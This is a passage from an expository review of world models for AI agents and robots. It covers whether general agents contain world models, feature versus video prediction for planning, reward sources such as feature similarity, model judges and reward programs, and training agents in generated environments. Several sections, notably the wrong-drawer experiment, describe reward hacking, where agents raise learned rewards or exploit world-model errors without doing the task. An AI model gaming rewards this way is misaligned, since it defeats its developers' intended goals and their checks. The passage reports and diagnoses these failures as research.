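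The guarantee covers agents that randomise only if their failure rate, δ, is below 0.5. In the store-credit test the two chances always add up to 100%, so an agent that chose its first action by flipping a coin would succeed half the time. That is at least half the best possible rate, but the tester would learn nothing about customers from the coin flips. When δ is below 0.5, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the gap between the two chances is wide enough, so the tester can again look for the switching point. The bound is looser than before. At a depth of 49 with δ = 0.1, it rises from 0.11 to 0.19 for P = 0.5, and for P = 0.01 it rises from 0.02 to 0.09, which is nine times the true probability.

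Cifuentes explains that the extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. An agent can then achieve a goal without detecting that it has. The goals also have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can act at random until it happens to have made the required number of attempts. The result would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, because in an environment where every state looks the same, an agent could achieve such goals perfectly and have no information about the true states.

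Nayebi reaches a more useful conclusion for agents that see only part of the state. Their behaviour generally doesn't reveal the hidden transition probabilities, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. But the agents must remember whatever changes their predictions of future observations, if their goals test those predictions. For example, two customers may both have just written "What can you do for me?", but one has already turned down store credit. An agent that has to predict their replies must distinguish the two conversations.

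### Information is not the same as planning

The theorems concern the information in a policy, which an agent can have without using it to plan. For example, an agent could look up its actions in a table that lists the best one for every history and goal, without predicting anything. A tester could still recover the transition probabilities from its choices, just as from those of an agent that simulates the future before it acts. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't establish what an agent uses its model for. The conference proceedings list their paper under another title, *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better than "need". To find out how a network uses its information, researchers have to examine its internal features, for example with probes.

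The theorem also assumes a much simpler environment than most real ones. The environment must have a finite number of states and probabilities that never change, whereas shops redesign their websites and customers' habits shift. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible accidents. The guarantee, already weak for rare mistakes, therefore doesn't apply to permanent ones. For example, the theorem can cover a double payment that someone can reverse, but not the permanent deletion of a customer database.

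Even perfect transition probabilities may not be enough for an agent to adapt when its environment changes. Suppose a shop's order page and its confirmation email always change together. The probabilities are the same whether the page triggers the email or the email system updates the page, so an agent can pursue its goals without knowing which is true. But if the shop replaces its email system, the agent needs to know which in order to predict whether the page will still update. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

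Useful agents may not be general in the theorem's sense. A refund agent could be excellent at its job but very poor at goals nobody trains it for, such as ensuring that at most three customers in ten accept an offer. The theorem would not apply to such an agent. Applying the result to real agents depends on assuming that ordinary long tasks require knowledge similar to what these goals require. This is plausible for tasks in which the agent must compare uncertain plans, but the proofs don't cover it.

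### What this means for the three views

These results give some support to training models to generate actions. If competence at long tasks requires a model of the environment, an agent trained only to act must acquire one as it becomes competent, and nobody has to build it separately. Zhu likewise notes that one can view an action policy as implicitly containing a world model. Richens and colleagues argue instead that if the difficulty of learning a model is unavoidable, developers may as well address it directly, since avoiding it was the main reason to do without a model. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it doesn't compare how much data or computation the two approaches need.

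For researchers who want to generate environments, the results confirm that it is useful to know what follows from each action. They also suggest that one could extract a model of the environment from a capable policy, which Richens and colleagues hope would help people check an agent's plans. However, this would take too many queries in any realistic environment. Even their toy environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and trying 50 values of k for each takes 100,000 queries. A smarter search needs only about six queries per probability, or 12,000 in all, but an environment seen through a camera has vastly more than 20 possible images, so training a model on recorded transitions is far more practical.

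The third view, that a model should predict only features, depends on how much an agent can ignore. The goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem can refer to any state. If the positions of the leaves outside a window were part of the state, a fully general agent would have to know how they move. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations when none of its goals depend on the difference, so a robot that only moves mugs can ignore the leaves. But developers have to choose the features before they know every goal users will set. If the features record where each mug is but not whether it is clean, the robot can't fetch a clean one on request.

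## Whether planning needs predicted images or only predicted features

V-JEPA 2 planned faster and more successfully than the video generator Cosmos, but the two models differed in too many other ways to tell whether predicting features was the reason. A better test would compare two models that differ only in whether they predict images or features.

### One model, two targets

In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a pair for a simple simulation in which a dot has to reach a goal on a flat surface. Each action accelerates the dot. The models receive a longer list of numbers in place of the dot's position and speed. Some of these numbers depend on the dot, and others are random noise.

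Both models use the same encoder and predictor and predict three steps ahead. One learns to predict the features of the future observation, while the other adds a decoder and learns to predict the observation itself. Each model is then used with the same kind of planner as V-JEPA 2. An attempt succeeds if the dot comes within 0.08 units of the goal.

The two models did about equally well when the goal was close. As the goal moved further away and the noise had more effect, the feature model did better than the observation model. The gap was widest on tasks that took about 25 planning decisions, where the observation model's success rate fell sharply and the feature model's stayed noticeably higher.

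The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because raising the "noise level" made training harder only for the observation model. The noise level is the weight of the noise numbers in that model's loss, and the feature model's loss has no such weight. The result shows that a model plans worse when it must also predict noise. In this simulation a designer could set the weight to zero, but with a real camera nobody can list in advance which pixels are noise.

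### Why unpredictable noise favours features

Cui and colleagues also offer a theory of why this happens. They define regret as the difference between the best plan's chance of reaching the goal and the chosen plan's chance. For a plan of T steps, they prove that

regret ≤ 2cT√R

where R is the world model's prediction error and c depends on how common the different states are. The error has two parts:

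R ≤ Σᵢ₎ₖ σᵢ² + sample error, with the sum running over all i greater than k

Here k is the number of features, and the σ values are the strengths of the patterns that link one observation to the next, from strongest to weakest. A model with k features can capture only the k strongest patterns. If the strengths are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, a model with three features loses only 0.1² = 0.01, while a model with two loses 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26.

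The sample error comes from limited data, and its bound grows with k because a model with more outputs can fit more coincidences. Suppose that in 50 recordings the leaves outside the window happened to blow left whenever the robot's arm moved right. A model that must predict every leaf may learn this as a rule. Pure noise adds no real patterns, so features that ignore it lose nothing and avoid the extra sample error. Cui and colleagues treat predicting the whole observation as the extreme case, which loses no patterns but has the largest sample error.

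This argument explains why predicting features could work better than predicting images, but doesn't prove that it does. It compares upper limits on the two errors, and the actual errors could be in the opposite order. The proof for plans of several steps also assumes that an observation and an action fully determine the next observation, which is false when observations contain random noise. Finally, the argument covers only unpredictable noise. A ticking clock is irrelevant to moving a mug but very predictable, so a model with few features might encode the clock and leave out the mug. H-JEPA failed in a similar way on real robot recordings, when its encoder learned features that identified the room but left out the arm.

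### Which features reveal actions

A planner can compare actions only if the features change recognisably when the robot acts. In *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this by training probes to infer a simulated robot arm's action from the features just before and after it. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect inference, 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average action, and negative for doing worse. They then trained each encoder to infer actions and tested it again.

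| Encoder | What it originally learned to do | R² as released | R² after training on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Predict features of hidden parts of videos | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| VideoMAE | Predict pixels of hidden parts of videos | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Web-DINO | Extract features from still images | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Cosmos image tokenizer | Compress images and reconstruct them | −0.36 | −0.29 |

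The paper's subtitle, "Prediction over Reconstruction", fits the poor results of the encoder that only compresses and reconstructs images, but VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, initially performed as well as V-JEPA 2. Learning from video may matter more than whether the targets are pixels or features, although the encoders also differ in their data and design.

Predicting features was not enough to make them informative about actions. When Yeom and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 further to predict the next features from the current ones and the action, its score fell from 0.46 to 0.33. Training it to infer the action raised the score to 0.86 with correct action labels but lowered it to 0.18 with shuffled labels. These results support designs such as Delta-JEPA, which add a decoder trained to recover the action.

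The scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Those in the table come from four tasks, and V-JEPA 2 as released scored about zero across all 26 held-out tasks. *LeanWAM* (2026) also ranked the encoders differently. A video generator's internal features scored 0.30, below even the compressed images from another generator's encoder, and rose to 0.66 after training on robot data. A high probe score also doesn't guarantee that a robot will perform better. Yeom and colleagues used several encoders' features as extra training targets for the robot policy π0.5, and none clearly raised its overall success rate under changed conditions.

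In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) tested planning directly. They froze several video encoders, trained the same small predictor on each, and used the same planner to open drawers and close doors in simulation. The planner almost always succeeded with V-JEPA 2 or its successor, V-JEPA 2.1. It failed most attempts with VideoMAEv2, which reconstructs pixels, and with VideoPrism, which learns partly by matching videos to text. When the team corrupted the images or covered parts of them, the planner succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts with V-JEPA 2.1, 12 with VideoPrism and 1 with VideoMAEv2.

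This is strong evidence for V-JEPA's encoders, but the study doesn't compare predicted features with predicted images, because every predictor in it predicted features. The encoders also differed in image resolution, clip length and training videos. The amount of video probably doesn't explain the result, since the first V-JEPA learned from about a tenth as much as V-JEPA 2 and did nearly as well in tests of the encoders alone.

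### Realistic video and correct physics

The evidence so far is against one argument for generated video, that a sufficiently realistic video must contain whatever a planner needs. Yeom and colleagues compared how accurately images could be reconstructed from each encoder's features with how well a probe could infer actions from those features. Five encoders with almost the same reconstruction accuracy had action scores ranging from 0.16 to 0.84.

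Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers, that video models learn what usually comes next in their training videos and do not calculate motion from physical laws. Collisions may look wrong, and the same action may have different effects at different times. Wu and colleagues distinguish smooth video from a consistent world. For example, a drawer might glide shut with no hand touching it, even though each frame follows smoothly from the last. A planner usually can't check such events against the model's own record of where things are, because only 6 of the 163 systems Wang and colleagues examined let a program query an object's state or physical properties.

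*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison of realism with usefulness for planning. The study trained the same kind of world model with six encoders on about 60,000 demonstrations by a real robot. Three encoders came from image generators and are designed to reconstruct images, while the other three, including V-JEPA 2.1, learned features for recognition. Each world model predicted in its encoder's space and had a decoder to turn its predictions into video.

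In one test, a planner received the start and end of a real four-step movement and had to find the actions in between. Its error was 0.42 to 0.52 with the recognition encoders and 0.54 to 0.66 with the reconstruction encoders. With larger world models, one reconstruction encoder produced the most realistic video on several measures, but it still had a larger error than every recognition encoder when the planner had to recover a single action.

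The team also ran a robot policy inside each world model. The policy succeeded in 34% of attempts with V-JEPA 2.1 and 17% with a standard image-generation encoder, though the gap narrowed in larger models. This is weaker evidence, because a world model that wrongly predicted success would also score high.

Generated video with imperfect physics can still be used for control. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a policy that generated video along with its actions completed 97.8% of familiar simulated tasks. The policy observes the actual scene again after each batch of actions, which limits the harm from errors in its video.

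### What features leave out

An encoder might omit a small screw on a table from its features, because the screw has little effect on any prediction until the robot has to pick it up.

V-JEPA does better on small details than this worry suggests. Alrasheed and colleagues tested whether encoders could recognise 22 kinds of pretended action, such as pretending to pick something up. V-JEPA's encoders beat VideoMAEv2 for small, medium and large objects. Their lead was largest when the only clue was a missing physical effect, such as a hand closing on nothing. But the object is at the centre of the action in these videos, so they don't test whether an encoder keeps information about a screw that nobody is touching yet.

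Other results show that features do lose useful information. Nilaksh and colleagues found that world models built on recognition features tended to preserve the purpose of a task but get shapes and contact wrong. In one prediction, a drawer opened less far than it should have. Models built on reconstruction features more often got objects wrong, such as a basket or a towel. When the team compressed V-JEPA 2.1's features from 1,024 numbers per image patch to 96, video generation got easier, but the four-step planning error rose from 0.42 to 0.55, eliminating the advantage over the best reconstruction encoder.

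Cui and colleagues recovered some of the lost information by giving DINO-WM features from an earlier layer of its encoder as well as the last one. This raised the success rate at pushing a T-shaped block from 64.0% to 77.3%. Supplying the last layer twice, which makes the input larger without adding information, raised it only to 68.0%.

### Starting a video without finishing it

World action models, which learn to predict video and actions together, are one way to combine the two approaches. Their designers disagree about whether the robot needs to generate video after training. *Fast-WAM* (2026) found that skipping this step reduced performance only slightly, whereas leaving video out of training reduced it much more. *GlanceWAM* reports that using a generated future improved results on simulated kitchen tasks by 7.8%.

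Zhou and colleagues largely explain the disagreement. They trained matched versions with the same network, data and training budget. On familiar tasks, the version that skipped the video was only 0.9 points worse. It fell far behind when conditions changed:

| Test | Generates the video | Skips the video | Starts the video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed camera, lighting, objects or instructions | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
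| Ten demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| New tasks, after training on video without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| Time per batch of actions | 287 ms | 62 ms | 75 ms |

The last column shows Simple-WAM, the team's own design, which runs only the first of the full version's ten video-denoising passes. The future frames are still pure noise at that point, but the network's internal features go to the part that chooses actions. In a separate test of a model trained to generate the whole video, the nine later passes improved success by at most 1.8 points.

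So the policy benefits from the features the network computes as it begins to predict the future, but gains almost nothing from the finished pictures. The pictures can even do harm, since an unfamiliar camera angle may spoil the generated video and mislead the policy. The network needs noise in its input because it has learned to predict futures only from noisy frames. Replacing the noise with zeros cut success on one group of new tasks from 97% to 10%. *iWAM* (2026) also uses a video model's internal features after one pass instead of generating the future.

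These results also support training models to generate video. On a real two-armed robot, Simple-WAM completed a new sorting task in 2% of attempts, and in 88% after training on video of that task with no record of the actions. Because the video showed the same task, this is weaker evidence that a robot can learn a new skill from general internet footage. All the matched versions used the same 5-billion-parameter network, with no earlier training on large collections of robot data. A different network or such training might change the result.

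Stopping video generation early leaves no finished video for people to check. Simple-WAM still trains on ordinary video generation, so its developers could probably finish a video when they wanted to inspect it. But the robot would have chosen its actions without the finished video, which might not match what the robot was about to do.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

So far, predicting features has worked better when a planner has to compare many actions quickly or when the images are noisy. Robots have learned new tasks from recordings without action labels more successfully with video generation, which is also the natural choice when a person has to review the plan. Most of this evidence comes from simulated arms moving a few objects.

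Most studies mix together how the encoder learned its features and whether the predictor's target is features or images. A fair test would separate these two choices by training all four combinations on the same recordings, with the same network size and amount of computation. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) similarly keeps the architecture and training procedure fixed while varying the visual representation and whether predicted video guides the actions or the actions guide the predicted video.

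Researchers should also compare the planners under two limits, an equal number of plans (such as 100) and equal time (such as one second). The first ignores the speed of feature prediction, while under the second a slow video model may lose only because it considered too few plans. Finally, researchers should choose some of the tasks after training the encoders, including tasks that depend on small details. Otherwise the designers can pick features that suit the test, and the results won't show what those features leave out.

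## Whether rewards should come from features or from a model's judgement

V-JEPA 2's planner compares plans by how far their predicted features are from those of a goal image. The same distance can serve as a reward for training a policy, which is useful because most real tasks come without a reward. τ-bench can check success with a program that inspects the shop's database, but a robot tidying a kitchen leaves no such record. People can score each attempt, but reinforcement learning needs thousands of attempts.

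A developer can compute a reward from a pretrained model's internal features or probabilities, or have a model generate the reward by writing either a verdict on each episode or a scoring program. Both kinds of reward can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward without doing the task. Recent experiments suggest that the choice between them matters less than whether the reward detects the particular failures the agent produces.

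### Scores computed from a model's features

The simplest method compares an image with a sentence. CLIP, a model from 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar features. If φ(o) and ψ(l) are the features of the camera image and the task description, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

R = φ(o) · ψ(l) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖ψ(l)‖)

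In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this reward to train a simulated humanoid from descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It learned five of eight poses perfectly, including the splits, but never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. Much of the similarity between image and description comes from things that never change, such as the presence of a robot. The team therefore added a neutral description, "a humanoid robot", and partly removed image features unrelated to the difference between the two descriptions.

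A goal image can replace the sentence. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, reward each step by how much closer it brings the robot to the goal g:

R = ‖φ(oₜ) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(oₜ₊₁) − φ(g)‖

Distance to the goal in feature space works as a reward only if it tracks progress, which ordinary features don't guarantee. VIP trains its features on videos of people's everyday activities. It treats the last frame of each clip as the goal and makes the distance from any earlier frame reflect the number of steps left. With these features, a standard planner solved about 30% of the test tasks, and 45% when it could search for longer. With other pretrained features, longer searches made the results worse, because the planner got close to the goal in feature space without doing the task.

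A video model can also supply a reward without generating any video. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on videos of experts and rewarded the agent when the model found what happened next likely:

R = ln p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁ … oₜ) + β · (exploration bonus)

The bonus is there because the most likely behaviour may not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but that sequence will practically never occur. Similarly, a robot that stood still got a high likelihood because consecutive frames of the expert videos hardly differed, so the team had to train the video model on every fourth frame instead. In the game Pong, the expert videos never showed the opponent scoring, so agents became erratic once the opponent had a point. The team fixed this by hiding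 the scoreboard from the video model.

### Scores that a model writes

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text, can act as a judge. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) give the judge the instruction and a video of the whole episode and ask for a score from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress that still violates major requirements, a 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means complete success.

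Other judges score individual frames, and a program must then combine them into one score. *Large Reward Models* (2026) averages the three highest scores. If the scores are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.8. This protects against a stray high score and against a low final score caused only by the arm blocking the camera. But a mug that reached the rack and then fell off could also get 0.8.

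A language model can also write the reward as code, an approach that *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) traces through several earlier systems. For the instruction "put the mug upside down on the rack", the program might be:

```python
def reward(mug, rack):
    if mug.touches(rack) and mug.tilt_degrees > 150:
        return 1
    return 0
```

Suppose the robot carries the mug to the rack but leaves it upright. With invented numbers, the feature and likelihood rewards might look like this:

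| Moment | Similarity to the instruction | Distance to the goal image | Reward for getting closer | Log-likelihood of the new frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.22 | 10 | | |
| Gripper holds the mug | 0.24 | 7 | 3 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |
| Mug is above the rack | 0.27 | 3 | 4 | ln 0.4 = −0.92 |
| Mug stands upright on the rack | 0.29 | 1 | 2 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |

The goal-distance reward totals 9 out of a possible 10, and the log-likelihood totals −2.30. A judge might give the episode a 4, while the program returns 0. The first three rewards would encourage the robot to repeat most of what it did, which helps early in training but later gives it little reason to turn the mug over. The program, by contrast, gives no guidance to a robot that never succeeds by chance.

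### How well the scores work

On 16 simulated tasks, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, gave agents a sparse reward for finishing the task and tested whether a learned reward helped. Two of the learned rewards come from video models: VIPER, which is Escontrela and colleagues' method, and Diffusion Reward, which measures how certain a video model is about the next frames. ReWiND instead estimates progress from pretrained features. These were the final success rates:

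| Reward | MetaWorld (12 tasks) | ManiSkill (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| With VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| With Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| With ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| With DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

Both video-model rewards did more harm than good. A likely video is not the same as progress, and the likelihood also responds to lighting and background. DiTaR, the team's own method, first learns features intended to keep only changes that matter to the task. It then measures the error e in predicting those features, and rewards a fall in the error over time:

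R = exp(−eₜ) − exp(−eₜ₋Δ)

The size of the gap is uncertain because the team ran the competing methods itself, and VIPER had come close to expert level on many tasks in its original tests. *Dream2Reward* (2026) also moves away from raw likelihood. It predicts the change that success would cause and compares it with what happened.

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models as judges on 2,831 robot episodes whose scores people had checked. On the five-point scale, GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised for robotics, by 0.91. The team's own judge, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 despite its small size. All of these models date from before 2026, so newer ones may judge better. Much of RoboReward's accuracy came from artificial examples of failure. Most robot recordings show successes, so the team created failures by pairing the same videos with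 instructions the robot had not followed, or by cutting the videos short. Leaving out these examples raised the error of a smaller version from 0.85 to 1.45.

The team then trained a real robot arm with each source of reward, and tested each resulting policy 20 times per task:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
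| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

A quarter-point difference in average error therefore accompanied a large difference in what the robot learned, but two tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. Its reward model is built on a vision-language model. After each frame, small networks take that model's internal features as input and output the robot's progress and the probability of success, so the model doesn't have to generate a judgement as text. The reward model learned from over a million recordings, partly by predicting which of two attempts was better. These comparisons let it learn from failed attempts, which are hard to label with an exact percentage of progress.

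### How robots learned to open the wrong drawer

Before trusting a reward model, developers usually check that it scores successes above failures and that the robot succeeds more often as training goes on. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, show that a reward can pass both checks while teaching the robot to use the wrong object. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it with different rewards:

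| Reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, but opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23% | 26% |
| Simulator's own completion signal | 31% | 16% |

Robometer computes its score from features and RoboReward uses a model's judgement, yet both amplified the wrong behaviour by about the same amount. The problem also appeared on a real robot, which opened only the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training with Robometer in simulation, compared with 8% before training and 10% after training with the completion signal.

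Robometer was barely better than guessing at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures, with an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure) of 0.54. It had looked accurate beforehand because its AUROC across all failures was 0.85, but most of those failures were clumsy attempts that achieved nothing and were easy to recognise.

A formula explains why both outcomes grew. If training maximises the average reward r, minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, then the best policy produces each episode τ with probability

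π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy. In the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all episodes 0.32, which means that the remaining failures scored about 0.18. With β set at 0.5 for illustration, and every episode given its group's average score, the weights are e^1.28 = 3.6, e^1.22 = 3.4 and e^0.36 = 1.4. Successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, both at the expense of the clumsy attempts. The reward model doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen. The failure only has to score better than the episodes it replaces.

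Developers can therefore test a reward before training by running the initial policy a few hundred times, labelling the outcomes and comparing the average score for each label. In a block-stacking task, Luo and colleagues used this test to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the share of wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two. The test compares only labelled outcomes, so someone has to think of the failure in advance.

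They fixed this by copying the simulator's state after each episode, putting every object the instruction didn't mention back where it started, and having Robometer score the new images. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, and wrong-drawer failures stayed at 16%. Giving zero reward whenever another object moved didn't work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

Rewards based on comparing images with text are no safer. A more restricted version of the experiment also used *LIV* (2023), features trained to match images with language. Wrong-object failures rose in 11 of 20 training runs, including some with LIV and some with Robometer.

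### Scoring predictions of what happens next

Similar problems arise when language agents practise predicting their environment. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces RWML, which, like BehR, doesn't reward word-for-word matches. It compares meanings instead. An off-the-shelf embedding model E turns the predicted state ŝ and the real state s into feature vectors, and the reward is

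R = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ was 0.2 for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 0.4 for customers' replies in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Suppose a customer turns down store credit and asks for a refund. A prediction that says the same thing in other words might be at a distance of 0.15 and get a reward of 1, while "the customer will respond to the offer" might be at 0.5 and get 0. Once a prediction is within the threshold, the agent can't increase its reward by rewording the prediction to bring its embedding closer.

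RWML rewards accurate predictions and never rewards success at the task, but it improved success anyway. These are the average success rates of small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Training on predictions | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Imitating the exact words | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Judge that gives scores from 0 to 1 | 3.6% | 33.7% |
| Judge that gives only 0 or 1 | 14.5% | 31.3% |
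| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |

The judge was a much larger language model that was given the real next state. It still gave full marks to a prediction that said the agent would see the contents of a countertop but named none of the objects on it. This is strong evidence against that judge and its prompts, but a better judge might have scored the prediction lower.

Embeddings can also fail to capture important details. After RWML, 76% of predictions on ALFWorld and 74% on τ²-bench earned the reward, but people who checked for every detail that mattered to the task accepted only 67% and 61%. A missing field in an order record, such as the delivery date, barely changes the record's embedding, so RWML uses a measure of word overlap for the output of tools. Without this measure, the τ²-bench result drops to 34.7%.

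### Choosing between features, judges and programs

Features usually take the least compute to use. CLIP encodes the instruction once and then each new image. A judge must process every episode together with the instruction, though a small specialised judge reduces the compute needed. A program also takes almost no compute to run once a person or a language model has written it.

Judges are the easiest to apply to new tasks, because they need only an instruction and a score of 4 is supposed to mean the same thing for a task with a mug as for one with a drawer. Text similarity also needs only a sentence, but goal distance needs a picture of the goal, and VIPER needs videos of experts. *Yuheng* (2026) adds that feature distances often have no fixed scale and become less reliable when the camera angle, the lighting or the robot changes. Judges' accuracy can also vary between datasets. In Lee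 and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's average error was 0.28 points on one robot dataset and 1.37 on another.

People can also check a judge's score more easily than a feature distance, because they can watch the video and decide whether a 4 fits the rubric, but can't tell by looking whether a distance should be 3 or 5. However, checking scores one at a time can miss a pattern like the wrong drawer, which shows up only when someone sorts the failures by type.

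A programmatic check is better than features or a model's judgement when software can read the outcome directly and the conditions for success are few enough to write down. For example, software can run unit tests, query a shop's database or read drawer positions from a simulator. The advantage is greatest when training is long, because the policy has more time to find errors in a learned reward. Liang and colleagues point out that most methods for generating reward code assume information about the state that real robots often can't get. The mug program, for instance, needs the mug's tilt as an input.

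A program can also miss part of the task. If it checks only the final database, it can miss that an agent filed a bank customer's dispute without first sending a legal notice. Another program can confirm that the agent sent a message before filing, but a model may have to judge whether the message explained the customer's rights.

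## Whether agents can be trained in generated environments

Whatever the source of the reward, a world model can generate the thousands of episodes that reinforcement learning needs, and the agent's mistakes, such as issuing a wrong refund, have no real consequences. Agents trained this way have improved on benchmarks outside the world model, though nearly always with some real experience involved. The main dangers are that the world model's predictions drift from reality and that the agent learns to exploit the model's errors.

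### Three ways to use a world model for training

The simplest way to train an agent in a generated environment is to generate a set of episodes once and have the agent imitate them. Developers can remove bad episodes first. But the set stays the same while the agent changes, so it may not include examples of recovering from the mistakes the agent makes.

In live practice, the world model responds to every action the agent takes during training. For example, a refund agent sends a message, the world model writes the customer's answer, and a judge or a program scores the episode at the end. The agent practises in situations that its own actions create, but each step requires a model call.

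Joint training also updates the world model on the new situations the agent reaches. This corrects the world model's mistakes only if some of the new data come from the real environment, because otherwise the model learns from its own predictions.

### Training in imagination

The Dreamer agents are the best-known examples of reinforcement learning inside a world model, which their developers call training in imagination. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3, which trained the world model and the agent together. Dreamer 3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples, but it needed 100 million steps in the actual game, which is more practice than a robot could do without causing damage.

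Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore trained its successor, Dreamer 4, without any access to the game. They used 2,541 hours of recorded human play, in three phases:

1. A world model with 2 billion parameters learns to predict compressed video frames from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. Small networks on top of the world model learn a policy and a reward from the recordings. The policy copies the players' actions, and the reward network predicts when a task is complete.
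3. The policy practises inside the world model. Each imagined sequence starts from a recorded moment, after which the policy chooses the actions and the world model predicts the results.

In the third phase, another network estimates the value v, the reward still to come. The target for this estimate is

Rₜ = rₜ + γ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

where r is the predicted reward and λ sets how far the target relies on later steps of the imagined sequence instead of the current estimate. Actions that lead to a higher R than the network expected become more likely. With γ = 0.997, a reward 1,000 actions away, or 50 seconds of play, counts for only 5% of its value. Experienced players need about 24,000 actions to get a diamond, so it helps that the team gave the agent a series of smaller tasks on the way.

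When tested in the actual game, Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes. No earlier agent had done this by learning from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a vision-language-action model that the team trained to imitate the same recordings. Practice in imagination also improved Dreamer 4's cloned policy, especially at the hardest tasks.

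This required an accurate world model. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. After the player placed a few blocks, the earlier model tended to add large structures that the player had not built. An agent trained in that model might learn that placing a few blocks is enough to build a wall.

Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against such optimism. Half of their training sequences showed players completing a task, and the policy copied only these. The world model learned its predictions only from the other half, which the team had not selected for success. The world model also received no information about the agent's current task, so it couldn't make a diamond appear just because the agent was looking for one.

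### Learning from a fixed set of generated episodes

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can simulate text environments well enough to train agents. For this project, called Word2World, they recorded GPT-4o acting in several environments and trained two models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to predict the environment's reply to each action. The better model predicted the next state exactly 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld and 98.6% in SciWorld, a text game about science experiments. Accuracy was 79% in WebShop, an imitation online shop, and 49% on a benchmark of open-ended tool calls, although some of those mismatches may be harmless differences in wording.

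They then trained the same small agent on either 1,000 successful episodes from the real SciWorld or 1,000 from the world model. The two agents did about equally well, and training on both sets worked better than training on either alone. This shows that generated episodes can be as useful as real ones, but generating them didn't reduce the number of real episodes needed, because the world model had itself learned from 40,000 real episodes.

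*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) presents Simia, which uses an existing model, GPT-5 or o4-mini, to write training episodes. The model is given one real episode, along with the tool descriptions and rules, and writes a new one, including the user's requests, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. Simia expanded about 5,000 customer-service episodes into 90,000. Training on the expanded set raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench from 36.9% to 58.9%.

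Even with 5,000 episodes of each kind, training on generated episodes led to better results on τ²-bench than training on the originals. Part of the benefit may come from the agent copying actions that a strong model wrote for it, rather than from that model's simulation of the shop or airline.

### Practising against a language model

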